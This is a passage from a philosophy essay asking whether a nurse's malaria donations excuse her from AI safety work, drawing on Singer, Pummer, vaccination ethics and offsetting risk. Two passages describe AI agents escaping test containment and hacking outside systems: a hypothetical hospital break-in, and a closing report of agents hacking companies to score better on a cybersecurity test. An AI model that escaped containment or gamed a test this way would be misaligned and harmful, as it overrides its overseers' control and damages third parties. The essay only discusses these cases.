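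That last point is close to Murphy's view, and the beach case is a problem for it too. The rest of the argument is a good reason to announce a standard of 10 per cent, since more people will probably give if they know when they can stop. But a standard can be useful to announce without being correct. Berg reports that even some supporters of the 10 per cent figure regard it as arbitrary. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found Giving What We Can, says there is no "privileged stopping point" short of doing almost everything one can. The organisation also offers a trial pledge that starts at 1 per cent.

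Alexander's point about a common scale also limits how free the choice of cause can be. If causes can be compared, then a tenth spent on bednets achieves far more than a tenth spent on a church organ, and it would be odd if both donors had done equally well by people in need. The norm measures only how much the donor gives, so she still needs premise 3.

A percentage of income doesn't always measure even the sacrifice very well. *How Much Should You Give?* describes someone who could earn $70,000 as a programmer but prefers to wash dishes for $16,000. A tenth of his income falls from $7,000 to $1,600, although the people who need his help are no better off. One solution is to take a tenth of what he could earn, but that causes a problem for a programmer who leaves a $200,000 job to work on AI safety for $80,000. She would still owe $20,000, a quarter of her new salary, and the $120,000 she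 gives up every year wouldn't count.

### Sacrifices over a lifetime

A better case for looking at totals uses Singer's own kind of example. In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, Timmerman imagines that hackers are taking $200 from a woman called Lisa every five minutes, and will go on until she reaches her bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds with a drowning child in each. Rescuing a child takes her about five minutes, and any still in the water when she enters the bank will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

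In Timmerman's example, Lisa can save twelve children in an hour at the ponds, at a cost of $2,400. Singer's principle implies that she must carry on each day until she has little left except what she needs to stay healthy. Timmerman thinks she must save a great many children but may stop early and go to the theatre on at least one day in, say, eighty years. If she may do so even once, the principle is false. A defender of Singer could answer that our intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. But Singer's argument also relies on an intuition about a child in a pond, and Timmerman points out that it would be hard to dismiss one intuition and keep the other.

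Lisa is excused for her evening at the theatre because she has given up so much. If half of her rescues had been from burning houses instead, she would have lost the same amount of money and would have just as good an excuse for leaving the ponds. This is the nurse's best reason for thinking that help given to one cause can count when another needs help.

In *When can you refuse to rescue?* (Oxford University Press, 2022), Pummer explains how help given elsewhere might count. He returns to the button that saves a distant stranger from drowning, but now a new stranger needs saving every hour. If each press cost £5, pressing every time would cost £43,800 a year, more than the nurse earns. It seems she must press the button sometimes, at a significant total cost, but not every time.

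Pummer explains that the sacrifices a person makes for others over her life amplify her permitting reason not to make another one. Someone who had done nothing for others would have to give up an hour to save a life, but for someone who has already sacrificed a great deal, losing that hour can be enough to make refusing permissible. He adds that she needn't spend her days thinking about all the people she could be helping, because she has permitting reasons not to do that either.

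This view takes something from each of Cullity's approaches. As the iterative approach says, the next person's need remains as strong a reason to help as the last one's, even after the nurse has given £35,000. But her permitting reason has grown stronger with each gift, so if she stops giving, she doesn't have to claim that the next person matters less because she has already helped others.

Pummer doesn't say how much help is enough in total. He is sure that a person must give up an hour to save a life and need not give up a decade, but he is unsure where the line falls between them. He also thinks that people with more money and well-being must sacrifice more. A billionaire who gives away a tenth of his fortune will do far more good than the nurse and hardly notice the loss, so he has a much weaker claim to have done enough.

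A lifetime total also doesn't settle when a person must help. Suppose the total is a tenth of her money and time. Over an adult life of fifty years, that is equivalent to five years' work, but nobody thinks she must spend her first five years as an adult doing nothing but rescuing people. Because she can spread her help out, she may refuse on a given day, but she can also easily put all of it off.

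### Help that never comes

Pummer considers a miser who could still help enough over the rest of his life, but never will. If the help he could give strengthened his permission to refuse today, he would have a good excuse on every occasion until it was too late to catch up. So would almost anybody with enough working years left, and premise 4 would be true of people who had never given anything.

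It makes more sense to count only the help that a person has given or can reasonably expect to give. Pummer leaves the matter open in his 2025 article, but he suggested in *The Rules of Rescue* that whether someone acts permissibly, given what she knows, depends on her reasonable expectations. A person who is quite unsure whether she will help later should start now. The nurse has ten years of bank statements to support her prediction that she will go on giving, while a student who plans to give generously once he is rich has no similar evidence.

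A related puzzle is whether someone's duties today depend on what she could do tomorrow or on what she will do. In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman (2019) imagines a woman, Sally, who has $500 and wants a concert ticket. If she waits until tomorrow, she could use the money to save three lives, but she would buy the ticket instead. Actualists think her duties depend on what she would actually do, so she has no duty to save the three. This lets her avoid a duty simply by being selfish. Possibilists think she should wait, because waiting is part of the best course of action open to her. They still think so if buying the ticket today would generate profits that save two other people, even though Sally would then wait, buy the ticket tomorrow and save nobody.

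Timmerman solves this by using both views. Sally is morally obligated to save the three and is open to blame if she doesn't, but since she won't, the practical advice is to buy the ticket today and save the two. He has in mind people who aim to do the most good they can, but the same combination works for a more modest duty. The miser can't excuse himself by citing gifts he will never make, and he should give this afternoon if that is when he feels generous.

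The nurse might say she will stop paying for bednets and save for one large gift to AI safety when she retires. That could be a sensible plan. But if she knows she would spend the money on a conservatory instead, she should give it away now, and she can't count the retirement gift towards having done enough.

Sacrifices already made are more certain, but they may not excuse someone from helping for the rest of their life either. Pummer considers a saint who gives up more in her twenties than morality could require in a lifetime. He says it may seem implausible that she may permissibly spend the next sixty years sipping margaritas. Anyone who finds this implausible must think that a large enough total sacrifice does not always end the duty to help.

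### A drowning child and a generous donor

On her way to work, the nurse passes a child drowning in a pond. She tells the child that she has given £35,000 to malaria control and would rather not spoil her coat. Most people would be appalled, though they wouldn't object if she refused to give the price of a coat to charity on top of her usual donation. Pummer asks whether we can rationally defend treating these cases differently.

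Two Kantian philosophers have tried to explain why we must save a child drowning in front of us when we may turn down most other requests for help. Karen Stohr, in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* (2011), argues that besides the wide duty to help others, we have a duty never to be indifferent to them as people with ends of their own. We can turn down most requests without being indifferent to anyone, but refusing to spoil a coat to save the child treats him as if his life didn't matter, so we must help him. Violetta Igneski, in *Perfect and Imperfect Duties to Aid* (2006), focuses more on the situation than on the helper's attitude. On her account, the duty leaves latitude because helpers usually have to judge whom to help and how. At the pond there is one child and one thing to do, so the helper has nothing left to judge and the duty becomes a perfect one.

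On both accounts, the nurse's donations to malaria control are irrelevant. They might show that she cares about people in general, but they don't show that she isn't indifferent to this boy. They also don't give her another way to get him out of the water.

Pummer's hourly button challenges Igneski's explanation. Each time, one person is in danger and a definite act would save them, yet it still seems permissible sometimes not to act. Igneski might question whether such cases prove much. She writes in her Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Rules of Rescue* that Pummer's explanations are of limited value to readers who do not share his intuitions. But anyone who shares this intuition still needs to explain why a single pond rescue differs from one every hour.

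Perhaps the difference is that people rarely come across a drowning child. Pummer (2023), in *Frequent Rescues*, asks whether it can be permissible to pass up a frequent kind of opportunity when it would be wrong to pass up a rare one that is otherwise similar. There is a good case that it can. Suppose the nurse comes across a drowning child once every ten years and spoils £200 worth of clothes each time. Always wading in costs her £20 a year on average, compared with the £3,500 she gives to malaria control. She can leave room for that when she decides how much to give. A reasonable idea of enough includes the occasional emergency, so at the pond she has not yet done enough. Lisa can't budget for emergencies, because they would take everything she has.

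### Is AI an emergency?

If the danger from AI were like the child in the pond, the nurse's donations would not excuse ignoring it. In a typical emergency, a definite act would help, the danger is near, and few other people are there to deal with it.

The nurse's case lacks the first of these. She can send £3,500 to an AI safety organisation, but no particular gift or letter of hers would prevent the catastrophe in the way that wading in would save the child. She would also have to judge which organisation to support and what it might achieve. Igneski's explanation therefore doesn't apply to her. Stohr's doesn't seem to either, because someone who looks into AI and decides to keep giving to bednet charities is not treating anybody's life as worthless.

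The danger might be close in time, which matters because timing determines whether people can still choose how to respond. Its physical distance can't matter much if Pummer is right about the button. If a catastrophe could happen within a few years, AI safety work would be more urgent, but that wouldn't settle what the nurse should do this evening.

Billions of people could help, but very few will. The friend can fairly say that the number who will help is what matters, as it is with Pummer's button. The lack of other helpers makes the nurse's help more valuable, but it makes everyone else's help more valuable too. It doesn't single her out the way being the only person at the edge of the pond would.

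For the nurse, then, AI is more like malaria than like the drowning child. Malaria kills children every day, and each death is an emergency for the clinic where it happens, but she helps from a distance and has to choose among many ways of doing it. AI could become an emergency for a particular person if he alone knew that something terrible was about to happen and could stop it.

### Three requests

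Giving to one cause is most convincing as an excuse for not helping another when both need the same money or time. It is a weaker excuse for refusing an act that would take nothing away from the first cause, and it gets weaker as the sacrifice involved gets smaller.

Suppose a surveyor with no connection to the AI industry earns $60,000 a year and gives $6,000 of it to malaria control. A friend asks him to give another $600 to AI safety and to spend an hour writing to his legislator in support of a law on testing AI systems. Then a stranger mistakenly emails him test results showing that an AI model due for release tomorrow will give anyone working instructions for a biological weapon. He knows that the regulator will stop the release if he forwards the email, that nobody else will forward it, and that doing so will take no effort and cause him no trouble.

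None of the philosophers discussed here considers his case, so the verdicts in the table are inferred from their views, assuming that the money and the letter would do a worthwhile amount of good.

| View | $600 more | An hour for the letter | The costless report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Demand | Must give it, to AI safety or something at least as good | Must write it, or do something at least as good with the hour | Must send it |
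| Cullity's own view | Depends on what he would otherwise do with the money | Must probably write it, unless something important needs the hour | Must send it |
| Murphy's limit | May refuse if he has done his share | May refuse if he has done his share | Must send it, because it adds nothing to his sacrifice |
| Ten per cent norm | May refuse | May refuse, according to Alexander | The norm doesn't cover it |
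| Pummer | May refuse if his lifetime sacrifices are great enough | May refuse on the same condition | Must send it |
| Stohr | May refuse | May refuse, unless he does so out of indifference | Must send it |
| Igneski | May refuse | May refuse | Must send it |

The $600 would raise his giving by a tenth. He may refuse if the $6,000 he already gives each year is enough. Otherwise, his donations to malaria control count toward what he owes but don't cover all of it. Even someone who thinks he must give more has no reason to insist that the money go to AI safety unless that is the better use of it.

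His refusal to write the letter is harder to assess. At about $30 an hour, his $6,000 represents 200 hours of work, so an hour spent on the letter would add half of one per cent. He would sound petty if he said that one more hour was too much to ask. An evening's writing won't alter the shape of his life, so the Feature Choice View does little to justify his refusal. But if he wrote whenever somebody asked him for an hour's work on a good cause, he might do little else with his evenings. Pummer's view allows him to refuse some of these requests, even quite important ones. A sensible policy might be to write a few letters a year, on whatever seems most serious. He could then justify not writing about AI if he had actually written about something else of comparable importance.

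No such policy could excuse him from forwarding the email, because Murphy's limit and Pummer's permission both concern how much a person has to sacrifice, and here he would sacrifice nothing. His past giving may amplify his permitting reasons, but he has none in this case. Noggle describes several moderate views as capping the sacrifices that beneficence can demand, an approach he thinks is flawed. Even someone who has reached the cap can send the email without exceeding it. If sending it would expose him to a ruinous lawsuit, he would have a permitting reason not to, and his years of giving to malaria control might make that reason somewhat stronger. But they would have to make it very strong to justify letting the release go ahead.

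## Duties that another cause cannot meet

Suppose the test results had gone to the right person, the company's safety engineer. The company pays her to find out whether its models are dangerous and to report it if they are. She couldn't defend staying silent by pointing out that she gives a tenth of her salary to malaria control. The fact that the report would take a month of evenings wouldn't excuse her much either. The substitution argument fails for her at premise 1, because her duty to report comes from her job and not only from other people's need.

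The Philosophers' Magazine divides the duties that can lead someone to rescue a stranger into duties of philanthropy, of choice and of justice. Philanthropy is another name for beneficence, and people can carry it out in many ways. People take on duties of choice when they make promises, join organisations or start families. Duties of justice, such as contributing to a practice one benefits from and returning stolen property, leave much less latitude.

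The duty to return stolen property is the clearest case. A man who discovers that his late uncle's silver was stolen must return it to its owners, even if they are well off and the silver would pay for many bednets. The magazine likewise concludes that any wealth rich countries extorted from poor ones should go to its rightful owners, who may not be the people it would help most.

The nurse has no looted silver to return. But if her friend could show that she has a duty concerning AI that comes from something other than need, her donations might be irrelevant to it.

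### Fair shares

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* attributes the classic statement of the duty to do one's share to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. When people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. Sailors, for example, rescue other sailors in distress, which makes every sailor safer, including those who never need rescuing. A sailor who ignored a distress call would wrong both the people in the water and all the sailors who would have answered his own call. He couldn't make up for the wrong to those other sailors by giving to malaria control, because that does nothing for them.

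Robert Nozick objected that Hart's principle would let people put us under obligations merely by giving us benefits. Suppose your neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign each adult a day to run it. You have sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thought you surely have no obligation to give up your day. Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Nobody can refuse national defence, so being protected by an army doesn't show that someone has accepted the benefit.

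Klosko replies that acceptance isn't necessary if the good is important enough. In his view, people owe a share when a scheme's benefits are worth what they contribute, the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly, and nobody could live a satisfactory life without the good. Defence meets the last condition, unlike broadcasts. The nurse's friend had trouble naming any benefit of AI safety work that she had accepted. If Klosko is right, the friend doesn't have to name one, but he still needs a scheme that supplies the good.

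### Vaccination and civilian service

Even someone who owes a fair share might be able to contribute it in another form. The debate about vaccination is a good test of this, because some philosophers think people who refuse a vaccine should be allowed to contribute something else.

When enough people are immune to a disease, outbreaks become unlikely and even unvaccinated people are fairly safe. For measles, this herd immunity requires a vaccination rate of about 95 per cent. Giubilini (2019), in *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*, points out that the usual argument for compulsion, that unvaccinated people endanger others, weakens as the rate rises. Jessica Flanigan had compared refusing a vaccine to firing a gun in a public place, but Giubilini answers that where herd immunity exists, refusing is more like firing at people in good bulletproof jackets.

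In his own argument, he compares refusing a vaccine to evading tax. One person's tax makes almost no difference to what a government can afford, but she ought to pay it because everyone needs what taxes pay for and sharing the burden is fair. Vaccination is also a small burden, since serious side effects are extremely rare.

In *Conscientious Objection to Vaccination* (2016), Clarke, Giubilini and Walker had earlier argued that people with religious, moral or philosophical objections may refuse vaccination if they make an appropriate contribution to society instead. They had in mind how pacifists are treated in wartime. *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* recounts that the US Selective Service Act of 1917 legalised conscientious objection to fighting, but only for members of established pacifist denominations such as the Quakers. Objectors could not simply stay at home, and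 Clarke's *Conscientious objection in healthcare, referral and the military analogy* describes tribunals that recommended particular forms of alternative service, either in a non-combat role or in the community.

*Liberty, Fairness, and the “Contribution Model” for Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies* suggests that objecting parents could pay a tax that funds research into cures or new vaccines, cook healthy school meals, or raise money for a charity seeking a cure. Merely inconveniencing parents is not enough. Michigan, for example, makes objectors attend an information session, which does nothing for public health unless it changes somebody's mind. The paper similarly criticizes the tax that Clarke and colleagues proposed, which would rise with the risk of infecting others. Such a tax is only a penalty unless the state spends the money on something about as useful as vaccination.

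The nurse's position differs from an objector's, even though this arrangement looks like her argument with official approval. A pacifist believes that fighting is wrong, and a tribunal wouldn't have excused him for preferring other work. In Charles Sturt University's *What do conscientious objectors to vaccination owe the community?*, Clarke says that making a contribution may also show that an objector is sincere. The nurse has no moral objection to AI safety work and would just rather help with malaria. She also chose her own substitute and judged it adequate, whereas a pacifist doesn't decide by himself what will count as his service.

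In his 2019 paper, Giubilini doubts that anything could be roughly equivalent to vaccination when herd immunity is at stake. Herd immunity requires nearly everybody to be vaccinated, whereas a country at war needs only a fraction of its people to fight. The country also needs hospitals and farms, without which there would be little point in defending it, so a pacifist who works in a hospital does something it needs about as much as fighting.

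Suppose 950 people in a town of 1,000 must be vaccinated against measles to prevent an outbreak, and 40 can't have the vaccine for medical reasons. If another 30 refuse it, only 930 are protected, and the town remains at risk even if those 30 help with another cause, such as cooking school meals. The only equivalent to vaccination Giubilini can think of is for refusers to confine themselves at home, which hardly anyone would choose and which would resemble a severe punishment.

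Giubilini co-wrote the more permissive paper, but his two positions are closer than they seem. Clarke and colleagues had already said the contribution should depend on how severe the disease is and how likely refusal is to cause harm. If refusals threatened herd immunity to a severe or highly contagious disease, the contribution could become so heavy that objecting would be permissible in principle but not in practice.

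Giubilini's doubt is convincing for the town with 930 vaccinations. It is less convincing for a town that has 955 and expects to stay at that level, where a refuser who paid for medical research might well do more for public health than one more vaccination would. He would ask why she should be the one to have that choice, when the town can safely allow only a few refusals. He is willing to accept a lottery that exempts as many people as the town can safely allow, provided that we would also accept a lottery for tax exemptions, which he suspects most people wouldn't.

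### Obeying the law as part of a rescue

In Giubilini's account, the duty to vaccinate depends mainly on fairness. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman tries to derive an equally specific duty from other people's need, which is also the source the nurse gives for her own duty. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, Wellman and Simmons (2005) defend opposite answers to the title question, and their disagreement is directly relevant to the substitution argument.

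In *Doing One's Fair Share*, a chapter of that book, Wellman imagines that Amy has fallen dangerously ill and will die unless Beth drives her to hospital in Cathy's car. Beth may take the car without asking, and Cathy would have a duty to lend it, because Amy's life is at stake and lending it would be only a small burden on Cathy. Wellman thinks a state is in a position like Beth's. Without police, courts and a single set of rules, people would be in serious danger from one another, and a state can prevent this only by making them obey, so he concludes that it may coerce its citizens.

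It doesn't yet follow that each citizen has a duty to obey, since no state would collapse if one person ignored its laws. Wellman therefore adds a principle of fairness. Citizens share the chore of rescuing their compatriots from lawlessness, and each person's part is to obey the law.

Simmons objects that a duty to rescue people in peril is a duty towards people in general, so a citizen could meet it by withholding his taxes and sending the money to famine relief. The people he helped would probably be in much greater danger than his neighbours. This is the same substitution argument, applied to obeying the law rather than to AI safety work.

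Wellman replies that lawlessness is an unusual danger, because people can escape it only if nearly all of them obey the same authority. If everyone were free to choose some other form of rescue, too few would obey any one authority for it to keep the peace. The man who diverts his taxes can do so safely only because most of his neighbours don't have the same freedom, and it is unfair to claim a freedom that depends on their being denied it.

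This is a good reply to someone who wants to pick which traffic laws to follow. Giving to malaria control doesn't entitle the nurse to drive through red lights. It is a weaker reply to the man who diverts his taxes, because he gives up as much money as his neighbours do and so isn't a free rider in the usual sense. They can still complain that he has decided alone what everyone else has to decide together. But this complaint assumes that the local scheme has a prior claim to his money, which is hard to establish if his duty comes from need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the question of why he should do his share in his own community rather than in a foreign state. *Political Obligations in a Sea of Tyranny and Crushing Poverty* agrees with critics who say that theories like Wellman's would direct resources to needy outsiders.

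Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, raises a different objection: a duty to rescue normally lapses when the rescue would be too great a burden, but states impose heavy taxes and sometimes send people to war. He asks whether we would be so sure of Cathy's duty to lend her car if she didn't get it back. Wellman answers that the benefits of living under a state far outweigh the burdens. Klosko points out that these are benefits to the citizen herself. Wellman had wanted to avoid appealing to them because he thinks a state can't justify coercing people by citing benefits they never asked for.

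Wellman's reply works best for acts that require little of each person and protect people only if nearly everyone does them. It also depends on a scheme already being in place.

### A share in preventing an AI catastrophe

Safety from AI is a public good in the economist's sense. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing to help, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. The friend could therefore argue that the nurse owes a share of the effort. If she did, her bednets would not cover it, just as they would not cover her income tax.

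But nobody has assigned her one. She isn't breaking any rule about AI safety work that her neighbours follow. Preventing a catastrophe probably requires a fairly small number of researchers, engineers and officials, and money to pay them. It doesn't require the same act from nearly everyone, as herd immunity does. In that respect it is more like policing. Giubilini says fairness doesn't require everybody to join the police, because taxes can pay enough people to do the job. If the nurse's government tests AI systems, she is already paying for prevention through her taxes.

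Another of Giubilini's ideas supports the friend's case better. He thinks people can act unfairly even when there is nothing to free-ride on. If a community has a duty to create a public good and hasn't done so, a member who refuses to contribute still fails to do her part. On this view, the lack of an effective scheme for preventing an AI catastrophe wouldn't excuse the nurse.

But he also says that a person's duty of fairness becomes much weaker if too many others don't contribute. He favours compulsion partly because it assures each person that the others will do their part. The nurse has no such assurance about AI. Without a scheme, she also can't tell whether her share is to write a letter, give a few pounds or give a few thousand. Nobody knows whether $10 billion a year would be enough, but if it were, a billion well-off people could raise it by giving $10 each. So even a duty that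 her donations to malaria control couldn't meet might cost her very little.

If her government introduced an AI safety levy, she would have to pay it as well as buying bednets. Until then, fairness gives the friend a reason to ask her to help set up a scheme, but not to ask for her £3,500.

### Harm and imposed risk

A person who endangers others has duties to them whether or not any scheme exists. In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome distinguishes duties of justice from duties of goodness. A duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, and nobody in particular has a right that we carry it out. We owe a duty of justice to particular people, and we wrong them if we fail in it. Broome thinks an individual's duty not to emit greenhouse gases is a duty of justice, because when we drive or fly for our own benefit, we seriously harm other people and give them nothing in return.

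He estimates, very roughly, that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy life. He thinks she can meet her duty by offsetting, which means paying for projects that remove as much greenhouse gas as she emits or keep others from emitting that much.

Bednets would be a much cheaper way to make up for six months of life. If $5,500 saves a child who would live another 65 years, half a year costs about $42. If the nurse had only a duty of goodness, she could send $42 to a malaria charity and fly as often as she liked. Broome thinks that people who simply want to improve the world can usually do more good with their money than by reducing their own emissions. But a farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood gets nothing from a bednet in Nigeria. If the nurse pays for the net, she has still harmed one person while helping another, whereas offsetting,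 assuming the project really works, stops her flight from adding to the danger the farmer faces.

Someone who offsets her emissions doesn't increase the expected harm, but she may still harm somebody. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that emitting a tonne of gas in one place and removing a tonne in another could change who is in the path of a storm decades later. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity conclude that an act that would be too risky on its own sometimes, but not always, becomes permissible when the agent also does something that reduces the risk by the same amount.

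Suppose a man drives too fast past a school every morning, but pays for a crossing patrol at another school, so that the expected number of injuries stays the same. The children at the first school are still in more danger so that he can get to work sooner, and their parents wouldn't care about the crossing patrol. Suppose instead that a builder has to bring lorries past the school for a month, and first puts up a barrier that keeps the road at least as safe for every child as it was before the lorries came. The parents have much less to complain about. A plausible explanation is that offsetting a risk works when it protects the same people whom the risky act endangers.

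If so, it should in principle be possible to offset risk from AI, because a catastrophe that would kill everyone threatens the same people whatever causes it. A company that raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points while funding research that lowered it by the same amount would leave everybody about as safe as before. A rise of 0.01 percentage points means 800,000 expected deaths. The company could instead save that many lives from malaria by spending about $4.4 billion on bednets, but nearly everyone on Earth would still be in more danger than before, and most of them live where there is little or no malaria.

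In practice, offsetting risk from AI is much harder than offsetting carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, and people can at least try to measure how much a project removes. Nobody can measure how much risk an AI company creates or how much its research removes, and the company has an interest in underestimating the first and overestimating the second. And if the company releases a dangerous system this year but its research succeeds in ten years, people have no protection in the meantime.

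### Promise, office and special knowledge

The safety engineer has a duty even if she hasn't endangered anyone, because she agreed to run the tests and other people rely on her to do it. Her employer can release her from part of that duty, for instance by giving the tests to a colleague. But if her manager tells her to delete a result that shows the model is dangerous, he can't release her from her duty to the people the model might harm, because only they are entitled to waive it. Speaking out might end her career. That risk would give someone with no connection to the company a strong permitting reason to stay silent, but it gives her a weaker one. The Philosophers' Magazine says that a lifeguard must take greater risks than a passer-by because he has accepted responsibility for the beach, and much the same is true of someone who has accepted responsibility for a safety test.

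A regulator's duty comes from his office. He may have a good deal of discretion, for instance over which of ten companies to inspect first, but he has to use it for the purpose of the office. If he skips an inspection, his donations to charity don't make up for it. Once he has done his job, he can spend his free time and salary on malaria control.

The surveyor who received the test results by mistake had made no promise and held no office. His duty came from other people's need, so premise 1 is true of him. Premise 2 is false of him, because he had no latitude over whom to help or how. Nobody else both knew about the fault and would report it, and only one act would help. An employee who happens to find a fault outside her own area of work is in much the same position.

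A person's rare skill, by contrast, does not by itself give anyone else a right to her work. Imagine a mathematician who could probably make real progress in AI safety, but who works on number theory and gives a tenth of her income to malaria control. Her talent makes her help more valuable, which strengthens her requiring reason to work on AI and may well make premise 3 false for her. But if talent alone gave others a right to her work, someone who could be an outstanding surgeon, judge or engineer would owe the same career to three different groups of people.

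Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give more weight to ability. They suggest that when people need a technology for their human rights, the duty to provide it may fall first on technologists if they are better placed to contribute than others, and that those who could help may have to do more when others fail to. This is a sensible way to decide who should act when somebody must. But on the account they are discussing, these duties are imperfect, so people have discretion over how to carry them out. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the mathematician must give up number theory for AI safety. If she were the only person who could prevent a particular catastrophe, she would be much more like the surveyor.

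### People who build and fund frontier AI

Some people's duties concerning AI come from what they are doing. Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and believes it has cut them off from the internet. The agents find a way out and break into an unrelated hospital's computers. The hospital has to cancel a day's appointments while staff get the computers working again.

This would be far from a catastrophe, but the developer would have harmed people outside the company. It would have a duty to the hospital and its patients to stop the agents, help repair the damage and prevent it from happening again. It couldn't meet any part of that duty by paying for bednets. Premise 1 is also false of the duty that the people who approve and run such tests have to contain the systems they are testing, whatever they give to charity.

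Funders can have similar duties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "technologists" to mean everyone with decision-making authority over a technology, including investors and policymakers. They are discussing who should share the technology's benefits, but their definition also helps assign responsibility for its risks. An investor can insist on safety tests before giving a company a billion dollars. The nurse's pension fund may own a few shares in the same company, but she has no say in what it does, so she can hardly be counted among the people imposing the risk.

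An investor or engineer might reply that somebody else would have taken her place, so she makes no difference. Giubilini discusses a case of Derek Parfit's that counts against this reply. Many torturers each press a button, and no single press makes a noticeable difference to the victims' pain, but the presses together cause agony. Each torturer still seems to act wrongly. Giubilini says this can't be because any one press was itself harmful, so there must be some other reason not to take part. If there is, it may also apply to an engineer the company could replace within a week.

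Many people who build frontier AI have a better reply, which is that their work lowers the risk overall. If other companies are going to build very capable systems anyway, it may be safer for careful people to be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable systems and influence the rest of the industry. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety research is possible only with access to advanced systems.

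Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent if a careful company stays out and 4 per cent if it takes part. Then taking part averts 80 million deaths in expectation and makes everyone safer. This reduction in risk is a much better defence of taking part than charitable donations are, because the people the company might endanger are the same people it protects.

It is hard to know whether the figures are right. Every company can say that its rivals are less careful. If three of them enter the race for that reason, and each makes the others hurry, the risk may be higher than if all three had stayed out. The people making the estimate also stand to become rich if it favours going ahead. They should want someone with no stake in the company to check it, and be ready to stop if the answer is unfavourable.

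Even if the company lowers the risk overall, it has a duty to take reasonable precautions. A fire engine makes a town safer, but the crew may not drive it with faulty brakes that they had time to repair. Similarly, if the company has reduced the risk from 5 to 4 per cent and could reduce it to 3.9 by delaying a release for a month, it can't refuse to delay on the ground that the world is already better off because of the company.

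## For whom AI safety work is one option among several

People who argue publicly about AI safety mostly ask what would do the most good, and seldom ask what anyone is obliged to do. Their conclusions therefore bear more on premise 3 than on the rest of the nurse's argument.

Longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do, draw some of the boldest conclusions. One of their arguments is that nobody with this aim can be neutral about AI. They want humanity to survive and knowledge, health and happiness to spread, and an AI system far more capable than people would probably either prevent both or do more for them than anything else could. The argument concludes that longtermists should work on AI and that it is a mistake for them to spread their efforts over a portfolio of causes. A portfolio makes sense if the causes are comparable,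 or if each extra person in a field achieves much less than the last. On this argument, no other cause has such high stakes, and the returns to AI work would have to fall a long way before work on another cause was as valuable. Even most longtermist biologists should therefore switch, because the field needs managers, writers and political staff as well as programmers.

The argument applies only to people who want to put impact first. It allows a longtermist to do something else for personal reasons, provided she doesn't tell herself that it does more good. It therefore doesn't imply that everyone has a duty to help, or that the nurse does. It also moves too quickly from what matters most to what each person should do. Even if the future depends mainly on AI, an expert on nuclear weapons might reduce the risk of catastrophe more by staying in that field.

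The careers advice that many of these people read has moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the dangers from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It still describes itself as cause-neutral and says it would change its focus if it stopped believing this. But its advice is for students and professionals of unusually high ability, mostly aged 18 to 45, who want to know where their careers would do the most good. It doesn't follow that someone outside this group, such as a 58-year-old midwife, has a duty to change careers.

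### Disagreement about priorities

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week in March 2025 debating whether one more person or pound would do more good by making extinction less likely or by making the future better if we survive (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). They voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and many gave their reasons in *Discussion Thread*, opened by the organiser, Tremlett (2025).

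The vote is a poor guide to whether a malaria donor should switch to AI. The organisers counted humanity's AI successors as part of "us", so a takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction if the AI systems survived. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the motion for this sort of reason, though he said AI risk deserves the most attention. The reasons people gave are more useful than their votes. Some thought improving the future matters more but is harder. Others placed no value on creating happy people, or expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea, and Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

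These people had probably spent longer comparing the options than the nurse has. If some of them still can't rank them, it is hard to call her unreasonable for having no clear ranking. But this doesn't help someone like Cotton-Barratt, who has thought about it and does have one.

AI safety is also hard to separate from other causes. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog worries less about extinction than about a rich and powerful civilisation that treats animals or conscious machines terribly, or in which a few people use AI to take control. Humanity already keeps tens of billions of animals in factory farms, and prosperity hasn't stopped it. Someone who campaigns against factory farming might therefore say she is already improving the future that AI will shape. That would be convincing if her campaign affected the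 values people hold when they make the important decisions about AI. If it only gets one supermarket to change which eggs it sells, she is doing ordinary good and has to compare it with AI safety work, as the nurse does.

Other writers think that catastrophic risk from AI already gets too much attention. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that this attention distracts from current harms from AI, such as discrimination, and from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They also point out that technology companies have a conflict of interest when their leaders set the terms of the debate. Jecker and colleagues want people to weigh catastrophic risk from AI alongside these other problems rather than ignore it. This fits the nurse's second premise well.

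Their claim that forecasts of an AI catastrophe cannot draw on empirical evidence is now dated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. This was far from a catastrophe, but it is some evidence about whether developers can contain their systems. It does not affect the complaint that poor countries have too little say in how AI develops.

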